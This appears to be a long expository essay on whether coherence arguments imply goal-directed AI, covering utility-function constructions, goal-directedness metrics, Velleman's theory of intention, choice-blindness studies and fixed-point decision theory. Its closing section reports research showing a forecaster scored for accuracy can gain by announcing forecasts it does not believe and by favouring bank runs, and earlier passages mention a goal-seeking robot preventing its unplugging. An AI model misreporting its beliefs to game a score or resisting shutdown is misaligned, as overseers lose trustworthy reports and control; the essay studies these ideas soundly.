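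An agent that follows the policy is certain to get a utility of 1, the highest possible, so the policy maximises expected utility whatever the agent believes about the world.

The same construction works for a robot that lies on the floor and twitches alternately left and right until its battery dies. The function gives 1 to any course of events in which the robot does exactly that, so the robot maximises it perfectly. If a random number generator drives the motors instead, the robot still maximises a function that assigns every outcome the same value, because every policy does.

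Shah's own version, which scores each step separately, needs a small change when an agent's actions can stop it from operating. Suppose the robot is on a table and its third twitch will tip it over the edge and break it. Following the policy earns 3 points. If the robot stopped twitching for one step to crawl back from the edge, it would earn nothing for that step but could then earn many more points. To prevent this, the function must award no points after the first departure from the policy.

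This robot differs from one that wants to twitch, though the two are easy to confuse. A robot that maximised its lifetime number of twitches would look after its battery and might stop people from unplugging it. The robot that merely twitches does neither. If it breaks, it has still maximised its utility function, which gave 1 to a course of events in which it broke at that moment.

Any behaviour can be described as maximising the expected value of some utility function, so that description alone doesn't show that a system has a goal or will protect itself. Advanced AI may still have goals. Shah thinks people will probably build systems that have them, and expects most systems with an explicit utility function to be goal-directed, since a function simple enough to write down usually describes a goal. But these are claims about engineers and machines, and they don't follow from the theorems.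 Shah also imagines an AI that can foresee exactly what each of its actions will lead to. It never faces a lottery, so the axioms require little more than that it rank outcomes consistently, which doesn't tell us which outcome it ranks highest.

### Simpler functions and narrower outcomes

Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts the construction but thinks it misses a connection. For Fernandez, a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as a maximiser. Someone could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but asking which move one would play to win is far quicker. By contrast, a program that prints "twitch" over and over would predict the twitching robot. A program that simulates the world, considers the alternatives and picks whichever scores best on Shah's function would be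 longer and no more accurate. Besides, nobody can write down Shah's function without already knowing what the robot will do.

Shah replied that many people with no technical training can best predict their laptop by supposing it has a goal, and asked whether they should worry about it taking over the world. This is a good objection to defining goals by what is convenient for a particular observer. It has less force against Fernandez's other suggestion of looking for the shortest program that predicts the system, because that does not depend on what the laptop's owner knows. But nobody can find the shortest program for a large neural network. A commenter added that checking whether a proposed AI is best modelled as a maximiser requires working out how it behaves, at which point one could see directly whether it deceives people.

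Another way to give the claim content is to limit what the utility function can score. Omohundro's traveller, who drives in circles, is inconsistent if the function can score only which city the traveller is in. If it can also score the time, the traveller may like a different city each day. Shah agrees, but points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem works with any set of outcomes, so the limit has to come from outside the theorem. The limit also has to be strict, because if the robot keeps a log of everything it has done, and the log is part of the state of the world, a function of states can still score whole histories.

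Training could plausibly impose such a limit. If the reward in reinforcement learning depends on results, a system that wastes time going in circles will do badly, so training is unlikely to leave it with a preference for circular routes. This argument seems sound for systems trained on results, but it rests on facts about training rather than a theorem about rationality.

Observers can also ask what a system would do in situations it never meets, as Shah did with the tic-tac-toe players and the reversed rules. Shah grants that calling a system a maximiser is a substantial claim if the utility function has to fit all of this counterfactual behaviour. But a policy specifies an action for every possible history, so a function that is allowed to score the agent's own actions will fit the counterfactual behaviour too. Counterfactual behaviour helps as evidence only if the function has to score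 something other than those actions, such as how much food a bacterium finds for the energy it uses in swimming.

### Pressure towards coherence

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, objects that Shah's argument is about logical implication, when probability is what matters. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues that an observer's ability to rationalise some behaviour does not make the agent coherent, because coherence also depends on the agent's actual preferences and beliefs.

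In Grace's example, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that is no better than the original. If the assistant wants its user to have a good membership and to have money, but weighs the two differently each time, then both the assistant and the people who built it have a reason to change how it chooses. An observer could still fit a utility function to the purchases by saying that the assistant likes this exact sequence, or likes agreeing to things.

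Grace compares this to two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other cannot agree on whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave identically, but the second is more likely to drive off eventually.

Grace expects an agent that resolves its conflicting preferences to become a less wasteful version of itself. An agent that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing some exact sequence of trades. Because it wastes less, it will usually pursue its goals more forcefully. Grace does not know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

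Ngo replies that nobody has explained what these internal preferences are. Grace suggests in a footnote that something might count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo objects that this defines preferences by behaviour again, so Shah's criticism still applies. He compares utility to a video game character's health points. Such a number might help a doctor decide whom to treat first, but "as many health points as possible" would be useless advice to someone designing an artificial liver, who needs to know about cells and metabolic pathways. Ngo thinks that understanding goals requires understanding concepts, instincts and desires, and that talk of utility hides how little we know about them.

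The couple in the second car are in conflict whether or not anyone can define a preference, so Ngo's reply does not show that the pressure Grace describes is absent. It does undermine the further claim that the result is an expected utility maximiser. Shah and Grace largely agreed in the end that coherence might turn weak goals into strong ones. Grace thinks the pressure probably does not exist for a system with no goals at all, and Shah thinks the step from being intelligent to having even weak goals is the less secure part of the argument.

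### Putting a number on it

Attempts to measure goal-directedness mostly start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that we may treat something as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. Their *device* responds to its inputs by some rule, such as "turn right at a wall", while their *agent* usually does whatever best serves some goal. The observer works out D, the probability of the system's behaviour averaged over many possible devices, and G, its probability averaged over many possible goals. If the two explanations start out equally likely, then

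P(agent, given the behaviour) = G / (G + D)

They tested this on a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Devices could react only to what was in front of them and to their own last move, and each agent tried to reach a balloon. When the system ran in circles for 25 steps, D was more than 200 million times as large as G. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, G was more than 900 times as large as D. A system that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 were enough, was still classified as an agent. A hundred random moves fitted both explanations badly, and the system was rated 92% likely to be a device.

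A system can count as an agent by this standard without planning anything. Orseau and colleagues mention a neural network from the Go program AlphaGo that plays well just by reacting to the position on the board. Describing its mechanism takes a very long list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is a short explanation. The result also depends on which explanations the observer considers. One system headed for the magenta balloon, then changed course for the green one. It looked more like a device when the observer assumed that agents never change goals, and very much like an agent when the observer allowed that they could.

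MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well a particular utility function predicts a system's choices. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. The utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. They imagine model mice at every level of success, each behaving as randomly as its level of success allows, and choose the one that best predicts the real mouse. The score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is

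MEG = average of [log p(action) − log(1/n)]

where p is the probability that the model mouse gives to what the real mouse does, and n is the number of available actions. If the real mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, so does the best model. The average of log p is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing would give ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum. So does one that always avoids it, since the function predicts that mouse just as well in reverse.

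Shah's problem returns if the utility function can depend on the agent's own actions, because any policy without randomness then gets the maximum score for goal-directedness. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think we would learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. The observer can instead choose a utility function that depends on something else, such as the mouse's position, and the goal-directedness score is then zero for anything the agent cannot affect. But an observer who chooses the wrong thing to measure may miss a real goal.

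A poor score can also mean that an agent is incapable rather than indifferent. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) allows for this by comparing an agent's performance with what its abilities make possible:

goal-directedness = (actual − baseline) / (possible − baseline)

The baseline is how well an agent would perform without using its abilities. Suppose an agent measures and plans well enough to build a tower of ten blocks, and random stacking produces a tower of two. If the agent builds a tower of eight, it scores 6/8, or 0.75, because its tower is six blocks above the baseline out of a possible eight. The score measures how fully an agent uses its abilities on a task that someone has set, and cannot reveal a goal that nobody thought to test.

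Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. A mouse searching for cheese in a maze that has none has a maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of zero, the same as a mouse that is wandering about. Even when there is cheese, the mouse's route may not reveal whether it wants that piece, any cheese or relief from hunger. If two mice race for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and this quickly becomes too complex to compute.

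These examples show that a score means little unless researchers specify the goal, the alternatives and the environment. But observers who agree on those will get the same number, and they can settle some remaining questions by experiment, for example by feeding the mouse first. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful in appropriate settings if researchers are open about their assumptions.

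Examining a system's internals may not reveal a goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that networks do not encode goals directly, though it may only show that goals are hard to detect from raw weights.

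Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked instead at a network's internal activity. They prompted the language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal in grid mazes. From its activity they decoded some of its planned moves and a rough map that included the goal and the model's own position. Its actions were broadly consistent with the map. Behaviour alone was harder to interpret. In a maze with a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. The model might have valued keys, or only associated them with doors. The decoded maps and plans are parts of a world-model and a policy, and the model could have both without storing any utilities.

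### A coherent system that only predicts

An ideal predictor reads the start of a text and gives the right probability for each possible next word, given everything it has read. It maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the right probabilities for each input and 0 to any others. This function depends only on the predictor's inputs and outputs. The predictor continues a story in which a trader gets rich as accurately as one in which the trader goes bankrupt, and it favours neither outcome in the world.

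The ideal predictor has no goal of predicting well, just as the robot has no goal of twitching. A forecaster who wanted a perfect record might bribe the referee of a football match to make the result more predictable. The ideal predictor gives the home team a 60% chance if the evidence supports that, and has no reason to interfere with the match. Its MEG is maximal if we score its own outputs, and zero if we score the result of a match that its forecast cannot affect. Fernandez's test is harder to apply, because the very short description "it gives the right probabilities" could fit either a mechanism or a maximiser.

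The case is also less clear when a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If a bank's customers believe the predictor, a forecast of a bank run may cause one, and a forecast of calm may prevent one. Either forecast would then be accurate. The ideal predictor by definition has no preference between them, but a real system might consistently favour one, which would look much like having a goal.

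The ideal predictor also suggests a way to become coherent that Grace gives little weight. Gustafsson's job candidate, who paid to trade contracts in a circle, could come to value each trade for its own sake. The candidate would then be consistent while still paying the dean $20 each time. This would be a bizarre change for a person, who has many other preferences about money and work, but it may be the easiest change for a network that has learned only to produce certain outputs for certain inputs. Competition would work against such a change, since systems that keep their resources tend to outlast those that give them away. The pressure on predictors to acquire goals in the world may therefore come mainly from outside forces such as competition.

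Developers are one source of that pressure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) classifies a language model trained only to model human text as not goal-directed, but adds that developers typically make it goal-directed through further training on instructions and human feedback. Ordinary software can also supply a goal without changing the model. A simple program could use the ideal predictor to find which of a thousand emails is most likely to make a customer pay, send that email, and repeat until the customer pays. The combined system would be pursuing payment even though the predictor was still only making predictions.

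## Human action as guided by self-understanding

According to the philosopher J. David Velleman, a decision works like a self-fulfilling prediction. A person forms an expectation about what she will do, and the expectation helps to bring the action about, much as a forecast of a bank run can come true because customers believe it. In trying to explain what makes an action a person's own, Velleman developed one of the most detailed accounts of how self-prediction could guide behaviour.

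### Knowing what one is doing

The account goes back to a puzzle in Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A woman writing a letter can say what she is doing without first watching her hand, while anyone else in the room has to look. Anscombe called this knowledge "without observation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains that she meant to rule out inference as well as looking. The writer may need to look to check that the pen is working, but she knows more than she could learn from sight or any earlier evidence.

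For Anscombe, people act intentionally when the question "Why are you doing that?" applies to what they do. The question still applies if they answer "For no particular reason", but not if they answer "I didn't realise I was".

Anscombe also imagined a shopper with a list, and a detective who follows him and writes down everything he puts in his basket. The two lists may end up identical. But if a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit" (Thompson 1998, *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*).

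Anscombe held that reasoning about what to do differs in form from reasoning about what is true. Velleman disagrees, and treats reasoning about what to do as a special case of reasoning about what is true. On his view, the shopper's list in Anscombe's example can also be a prediction. It describes what ends up in the basket, as does the list made by the detective following the shopper, but the shopper's list is accurate because the shopper acts on it.

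### How a prediction becomes an action

In *Self to Self*, Velleman (2020) describes someone pottering around the office at the end of the day who finally says "I'm going home". She says it because saying it will get her moving, not because she was already about to leave.

We can call her Ines and suppose that her motives have numerical strengths, though Velleman does not assign any. Her desire to go home because she is tired has a strength of 6, her desire to have a drink with colleagues has a strength of 5, and her desire to answer her emails has a strength of 3. In Velleman's theory, she also wants to understand what she is doing. Once she expects to do something, doing it will make sense to her and doing anything else will puzzle her. We can suppose that this adds 2 to the strength of her motive for whatever she expects to do.

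If Ines expects to go home, her motive for going home outweighs her motive for having the drink by 8 to 5. If she expects to have the drink, that motive is stronger by 7 to 6. Either expectation would be accurate if she formed it, so her motives allow either outcome. But if she tells herself that she will stay and answer the emails, their pull rises only to 5, below the 6 for going home, and she goes home anyway, which Velleman calls weakness of will.

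Ines settles on the expectation that best fits her picture of herself and her situation. Going home makes more sense if she thinks of herself as someone who keeps her evenings free, while going for the drink makes more sense if she is trying to be more sociable. For Velleman, her reasons for acting are whatever would make the action intelligible to her in this way. Her desires still matter, but they count as reasons because they help explain the action, as "I was tired" explains going home.

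Velleman's *Practical Reflection* (1989) defines an intention as an expectation that fulfils itself, arises from a desire for its fulfilment, and represents itself as having both features. On this view, when Ines says "I'm going home", she means roughly that she is going home partly because she has just said so.

Velleman also applies the idea to Gilbert, a robot that Daniel Dennett imagined. Gilbert narrates its own life, and Dennett has the story follow the events, so if someone hits Gilbert with a baseball bat, the story soon includes a baseball bat. Velleman adds that the story can also influence the events. One routine might be steering Gilbert to the supply closet for new batteries while another steers it to the library for a book. If Gilbert announces that it is going to the library, its disposition to keep its story and its life in agreement can be enough to make it go there, unless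 it needs the batteries too urgently.

The story also has to be coherent. If Gilbert is stuck in the closet and reports that it is getting frightened, "I'm breaking down the door" continues the story better than "I think I'll back up my hard disk". Gilbert then has two causes for breaking down the door, its fear and its description of itself as afraid.

### Believing without intending, and the reverse

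The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks of intentions as plans, which people use to coordinate with others and with their own future selves. He argues against Velleman that people expect to do many things they do not intend. Someone may believe she is about to trip over a step or mispronounce a word. If people tend to make their expectations about themselves come true, this tendency should push her to do so.

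Holton (2009) describes a similar case in *Velleman on Intention*. An insomniac believes that he will not fall asleep and knows that this belief keeps him awake, but he does not intend to stay awake. Velleman's definition gives the right answer because the insomniac's belief does not come from a desire to stay awake.

That settles which expectations count as intentions, but Bratman also objects to what the wish for self-understanding would make people do. A defender can reply that this wish is weak. It might count slightly in favour of tripping, but the wish not to get hurt counts far more heavily against it.

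Velleman is also willing to accept that people sometimes fulfil unwelcome beliefs about themselves. The psychologist Prescott Lecky, in *Self-Consistency* (1945), described intelligent pupils who went on misspelling words despite years of extra teaching. Lecky thought they had come to see themselves as poor spellers and were acting consistently with that belief. Velleman would like to believe that Lecky exaggerated a real effect, but admits that his reasons are philosophical and not empirical.

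Intention without belief is a problem too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a forgetful man intends to post his bills on the way to work but doesn't believe he will. In Donald Davidson's example, a man presses hard as he writes to make ten carbon copies, without knowing whether he is succeeding. One could say both men intend only to try, but the forgetful man may doubt that he will even try.

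A better answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, is that belief comes in degrees, and that forming an intention makes a person more confident that they will carry it out. On this view, intention is linked to prediction but not identical to it. Clark takes a different middle position in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, where intending to do something entails believing that one will do it, but the intention is not that belief.

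### Believing ahead of the evidence

Before Ines decides, she has no good evidence that she will go for a drink. If deciding to go means coming to believe anyway that she will, then decision is, in Paul Grice's phrase, "a case of licensed wishful thinking". Grice thought instead that people first form an intention, which is not a belief, and then infer what they will do from that intention and what they know of their abilities.

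Velleman replies that a person may adopt a belief ahead of the evidence if she knows that, once she holds it, it will be true and she will have enough evidence for it. Ines meets this condition because she knows that she will go for a drink if she expects to, and once she expects to, the expectation itself is good evidence that she will.

*Intention as Faith* (Langton, 2004) compares such beliefs to the faith of William James's climber, who can escape only by a leap he has never tried. Confidence will steady his feet and doubt will make him fall, so he will be right whichever he believes. It is doubtful whether anyone could become confident simply by noticing this, or whether it would be rational to do so. Holton gives a purer example of the problem, in which a box contains a square of card that has whatever colour you believe it has. Any belief about the colour would be true, but it is unclear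 whether you could form one.

Perhaps not, but Ines's tiredness and her view of herself favour some expectations over others, whereas nothing favours green over red. The card still shows a difficulty for any theory of this kind, including the formal versions. When several beliefs would each make themselves true, an agent cannot use accuracy to choose between them. Antill's dissertation, *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, proposes believing whatever would be best if it were true. An agent that follows this advice needs a standard of what is best before it can settle on a belief, and that standard is something like a utility function. Velleman relies instead on what makes sense to the agent.

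Langton also objects that people would not recognise the motive Velleman attributes to them. On Velleman's theory, a shopper puts butter in the basket partly because he wants to know what he is doing, but the shopper would surely deny that this was his aim. Velleman compares the aim to avoiding pain while moving about, which guides people without their thinking of it. Langton answers that people would readily accept that they had been avoiding pain, but would reject Velleman's explanation of why they picked up the butter. If Velleman is right, people are mistaken about their own motives every time they act on an intention. That is odd, though experiments on how people explain their choices make it less so.

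### The aim that remains

Velleman's theory needs at least one motive, the drive to make sense of oneself, that does not come from a person's self-image. It may therefore disappoint someone looking for an agent without built-in aims.

Clark, Schapiro and colleagues (2014), in *Special Issue VII* of the journal *Abstracta*, debate the theory with Velleman, who describes the drive toward self-understanding as *second-order*, meaning that it concerns how a person acts on other motives. For example, someone sobbing uncontrollably might get hold of herself and settle down to a good cry. Grief moves her throughout, but she now sees what she is crying about and carries on partly because crying makes sense. If she had been unable to think of any reason for crying, her tears would have tapered off. The drive can reinforce the grief or oppose it, but it could not have started the crying alone, just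 as nobody can pursue efficiency without some other goal to pursue efficiently.

Clark doubts that there has to be one such drive. A person looking for her keys wants to find them, and a person looking for a dog wants to find it, but neither needs a general desire to find whatever she looks for. Similarly, someone cooking shrimp might want only to understand what he is doing with the shrimp. Velleman replies that this would not help him decide whether to cook. To choose between cooking and going out, he has to ask which makes more sense, and that requires an aim that covers both.

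This is a good reply to Clark, but it confirms that a general aim is built in. Velleman later described it as an aim of the person's mental machinery instead of a desire, but it is still built in. The aim is very different from a pre-set utility function, because nobody has to rank the outcomes beforehand. An observer could score each of Ines's options by how much sense it makes to her and describe her as choosing the highest score, but the scores would depend on her other motives and her picture of herself, and would change as these did.

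### Reading one's attitudes from one's behaviour

Velleman drew on social psychology to argue that people have this drive. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith gave people an extremely tedious task, then offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. Those who received $20 still thought the task was tedious, while those who received $1 came to believe that they had enjoyed it.

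Festinger and Carlsmith thought that the second group had changed their minds to relieve a conflict between what they believed and what they had said. Daryl Bem's *self-perception theory* explains the change without such a conflict. According to Bem, people often work out their own attitudes as an onlooker would. An onlooker who sees someone praise a task for $20 can attribute the praise to the money. If the payment is only $1, the onlooker naturally concludes that the speaker meant it, and the speaker draws the same conclusion.

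Velleman cites later experiments as showing that motivation does play a part. He argues that Bem's theory needs it too, since people must want an explanation before they look for one. The motive also matters to the question of where goals come from, because inference can explain how Ines comes to think of herself as sociable, but not why she would then act sociably.

Dolf Zillmann and colleagues tested that second step in an experiment. Someone angered the participants, who then exercised vigorously. Those who could retaliate soon afterwards did so less intensely than those who had to wait longer. The researchers' explanation is that the first group knew exercise was making their hearts race, while the second had stopped thinking about the exercise and took their remaining agitation for anger. Few people find it flattering to be angry, so a wish to think well of themselves probably doesn't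 explain the result. But the provocation had already made the participants angry, and their view of themselves affected only how strongly they acted on that anger.

### Defending a choice one never made

In a 2005 experiment, the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues gave people false information about their own choices. The 120 participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and picked the face they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead.

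Participants noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time, and about a quarter even counting those who later claimed to have been suspicious. Many went on to explain why they preferred a face they had just turned down. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that these explanations did not differ significantly from ordinary ones on measures such as certainty, detail and emotion. The effect, which the researchers named *choice blindness*, also occurs with food. *Magic on the Menu* describes a study by Hall and colleagues (2010) in which shoppers tasted two jams, picked one, and then tasted again from a double-ended jar that the experimenter had secretly turned upside down. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps of jam or tea.

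These results show that people can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. But a false belief about a past choice is relevant to goals only if it also changes later preferences. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* recounts that psychologists had long thought choosing changes preferences, because people tend to rate an item higher after choosing it and lower after rejecting it. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that the usual experiments could produce this pattern even if nobody's preferences changed.

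Suppose Omar has a stable liking of 7 out of 10 for a painting of a harbour and 5 for one of an orchard. Ratings are imprecise, and on Monday he gives both a 6. He then chooses the harbour, and on Tuesday he rates the paintings 7 and 5. Omar liked the harbour more all along, and his choice revealed a preference that his first ratings had missed, even though choosing appears to have driven the ratings apart by two points. Chen and Risen proved that this effect will widen the average gap in a large group even if nobody's liking changes, so a wider gap is not by itself evidence that choosing changes preferences.

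One way around the problem is to have people choose blindly, so that their preferences cannot guide the choice. In *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, 20 people chose this way between two faces they had liked equally. They later rated the "chosen" face higher than before, while their ratings of the other did not change significantly.

Choice blindness offers another way, since the experimenter decides which choices to reverse. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2014) added a second round of choices and further ratings to the face experiment. Participants became more likely to choose the faces they had rejected but believed they had picked, and rated them as more attractive. Chen and Risen's criticism does not explain this, because participants had actually chosen the other faces.

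The same method has worked on political opinions, which matter more to people. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) secretly reversed some of participants' answers to a political questionnaire, and participants corrected only about half of the reversals. When the researchers asked again, including a week later, participants' attitudes had shifted towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments for the false answers. This is close to what Velleman would expect, since those people had fitted the false answers into an account of what they thought and why.

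### Telling people what they are

Other researchers have tried to change people's behaviour by telling them what they are like. Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975) repeatedly told some schoolchildren that they were tidy and others that they ought to be. Both groups littered less at first, but only the children told that they were tidy continued to litter less. The others were soon littering as much as a comparison group.

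The second message was also nicer to hear, so Grusec and Redler (1980) compared descriptions with praise. Children won marbles in a game and gave some to poor children when an experimenter prompted them. The experimenter then praised some of the children for giving, told others that they were the kind of children who like to help, and made no comment to the rest. Among eight-year-olds, those who were praised and those who were described as helpful both gave more marbles later, but only the description made them more generous with something new, a set of coloured pencils.

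Velleman concedes that the children may simply have wanted to earn a flattering description. The best test would be whether people also act in line with unflattering descriptions. Aronson and Carlsmith (1962) led some people to believe that they were bad at a task, then gave them a run of apparent successes. When offered another try, these people changed many of their successful answers, as if to go back to failing. Only some later attempts to repeat the result have succeeded.

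The evidence that subtle changes in wording affect behaviour is weaker. Bryan, Walton and colleagues (2011) asked some registered voters in the United States how important it was to them "to be a voter" in a coming election, and asked others how important it was "to vote". Turnout was 11 to 14 percentage points higher among those who read "to be a voter". Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016) repeated the comparison with thousands of people in primary elections and found no effect. Bryan's group objected that uncompetitive primaries were a poor test. Gerber, Huber and Fang (2018) ran another large experiment to address such objections and again found no effect.

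Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) then reanalysed the first replication and argued that its negative result depended on questionable choices in the analysis. Even if they are right, the effect is much less dependable than the original study suggested. Velleman cites an older finding that people become more likely to vote after predicting that they will, but Smith, Gerber and Orlich (2003) failed to replicate it. Choice blindness studies provide firmer evidence that a self-image can shift preferences. Their participants believed that they had already made the choice or held the opinion, and that belief may be harder to dismiss than a noun in a survey.

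None of these experiments created a motive from nothing. The psychologist Carl Rogers, who held a view much like Lecky's, wrote in 1951 that a person who sees himself as having no aggressive feelings cannot express aggression directly. He still has the need, and if he ends up acting on it, he will say that he did not know what he was doing. People also feel hunger, pain and tiredness whether or not they think of themselves as having them.

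Grusec and Redler also ran their experiment with five- and six-year-olds. Neither praise nor being described as helpful had any effect, and the researchers suggested that children of that age do not yet understand what it means to have a lasting trait. Children that young do already have desires, such as wanting to eat when hungry or to keep their marbles.

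## Formal models in which actions are self-fulfilling beliefs

Ines could have accurately expected either to go home or to go for a drink, and in Velleman's theory she settled on whichever made more sense to her. Some decision theorists have sketched models in which an agent makes all its choices in a similar way. The agent has *credences*, degrees of confidence between 0 and 1, and it acts by settling on credences that come true because it holds them. Using numbers makes it easier to see what an agent needs besides accurate beliefs to decide what to do.

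### Choosing among accurate beliefs

*FixDT* (Demski, 2023) sets out fixed-point decision theory, an idea that came largely from Scott Garrabrant. Most theories start with an agent that already has probabilities, but this one starts with an agent that has a map, b. For any credence p that the agent might hold in an event, b(p) is the probability the agent thinks the event would then have. If the event is tomorrow's sunrise, b(p) is the same whatever p is. If the event is a magic spell working, and the spell works only for people who believe in it, b(p) rises with p.

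The agent may settle only on a *fixed point*, a credence p for which b(p) = p, because any other credence would be inaccurate as soon as the agent held it. If there are several fixed points, the agent must choose the one with the highest expected utility.

For example, suppose a robot's motor responds to the robot's credence that the motor will start. A controller makes three random draws, each of which comes up "on" with probability p, and follows the majority. The chance of at least two "on" draws is

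b(p) = 3p² − 2p³

Setting this equal to p gives the fixed points 0, 1/2 and 1. If the robot begins with a credence of 0.6, the motor would start with probability 0.648. If the robot then adopts 0.648 as its credence, the probability becomes 0.716, then 0.803, then 0.899, and so on towards 1. Starting from 0.4, the same procedure gives 0.352, 0.284, 0.197 and so on towards 0.

Like James's climber, who will be right whichever he believes, the robot cannot use accuracy to choose between the fixed points. FixDT uses a utility function to choose. If starting the motor is worth 10 and leaving it off is worth 4, the three fixed points have expected utilities of 4, 7 and 10, so the robot settles on a credence of 1 and the motor starts.

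The robot could not adopt just any credence it found useful. If it tried to settle on 0.9, it would know that the motor would then start with probability 0.972, so its actual credence would not be 0.9.

Some maps have no fixed point. For example, the claim "your credence in this claim is below one half" is true at any credence below one half and false at any other. Demski therefore requires b to be continuous, so that it cannot jump, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one fixed point. For the claim above, b would fall steeply from 1 to 0 around one half, and the agent would settle on a credence close to one half.

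The model is appealing partly because the agent needs no list of possible actions. Usually, an agent is thought to work out its probabilities and then use a separate procedure to choose an action. In FixDT, the agent decides by choosing its credences, and a motor is just a part of the world that responds to them. Demski compares a typist, whose fingers respond to what the typist expects them to type, with a general whose troops go where the general expects to station them.

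### Learning what one controls

Demski is pessimistic about how an agent would learn the map. The robot observes only whether the motor starts, not the probability that it will. It can favour hypotheses that were moving its credence towards what then happened, but at a fixed point of the true map, the true hypothesis doesn't move its credence at all.

Suppose the robot gives equal weight to the true map and to a false hypothesis that the motor starts with half the probability the robot expects. Its overall map is the average of the two, (3p² − 2p³)/2 + p/4, whose only fixed point is 0. The robot therefore expects the motor to stay off, and the motor stays off. Both hypotheses predicted this, so the robot has no reason to trust the false one less. It never discovers that it could have started the motor.

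The prospects are better around fixed points that attract nearby credences, as 0 and 1 do in the robot's true map. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing *FixDT*, sketched an example with two switches, each either up or down. The agent controls one of them, the other behaves like a fair coin, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The probability that the controlled switch goes up is more extreme than the agent's credence that it will. By Kosoy's formula, a credence of 0.68 gives a probability of about 0.85. At first the agent thinks it equally likely to control either switch. The average of 0.85 and 0.5 is about 0.68, so it can settle on that credence for each switch. It then finds that one switch is up about 85% of the time and the other only half the time. As it learns which one it controls, its credence that this switch will be up rises towards 1.

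If the switch dampened the agent's expectations instead, one half would be the only fixed point, and the agent would have nothing to choose. Kosoy thinks an agent can manage well enough with attracting fixed points alone. Demski worries that those fixed points may be bad. In his example, a news network honestly forecasts bank runs, and about 5% more runs happen than it forecasts. Each time the network corrects for this, its higher forecast causes more runs. The network could lower its forecasts by 10%, but then they would no longer be its real probabilities, and viewers who noticed might add the 10% back.

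### Forecasts that improve their own scores

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that an agent rewarded for accurate predictions need not end up at a fixed point. A *proper scoring rule* scores forecasts so that honest ones get the best expected score, provided that the forecast cannot affect the event. One such rule penalises a forecaster by the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

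Suppose the forecast does affect the event, so that a forecast of p gives it a probability of 0.36 + 0.4p. The only fixed point is 0.6, where the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A forecast of 0.8 makes the probability 0.68, and the expected penalty is then 0.68 × 0.2² + 0.32 × 0.8² = 0.232. The forecaster therefore does better by announcing 80% while believing 68%, because the exaggerated forecast makes the event more predictable, which lowers the expected penalty by more than the error raises it.

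Oesterheld and colleagues found cases like this for every scoring rule under which honesty is normally the single best policy. They also showed that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. If there are only two outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited, a designer can choose a rule that brings the best forecast as close to a fixed point as desired, but the rule must then penalise mistakes about some probabilities vastly more than mistakes about others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee this accuracy.

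Even a scoring rule that leads to fixed points gives the forecaster preferences among them. In the paper's example of a newspaper that forecasts a bank run, the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the two-outcome rules, either the highest or the lowest fixed point always scores best. The forecaster could therefore have a reason to cause or prevent a bank run, although nobody gave it a goal concerning banks. A forecaster that maximises its expected score is an expected utility maximiser, with the score as its utility function.

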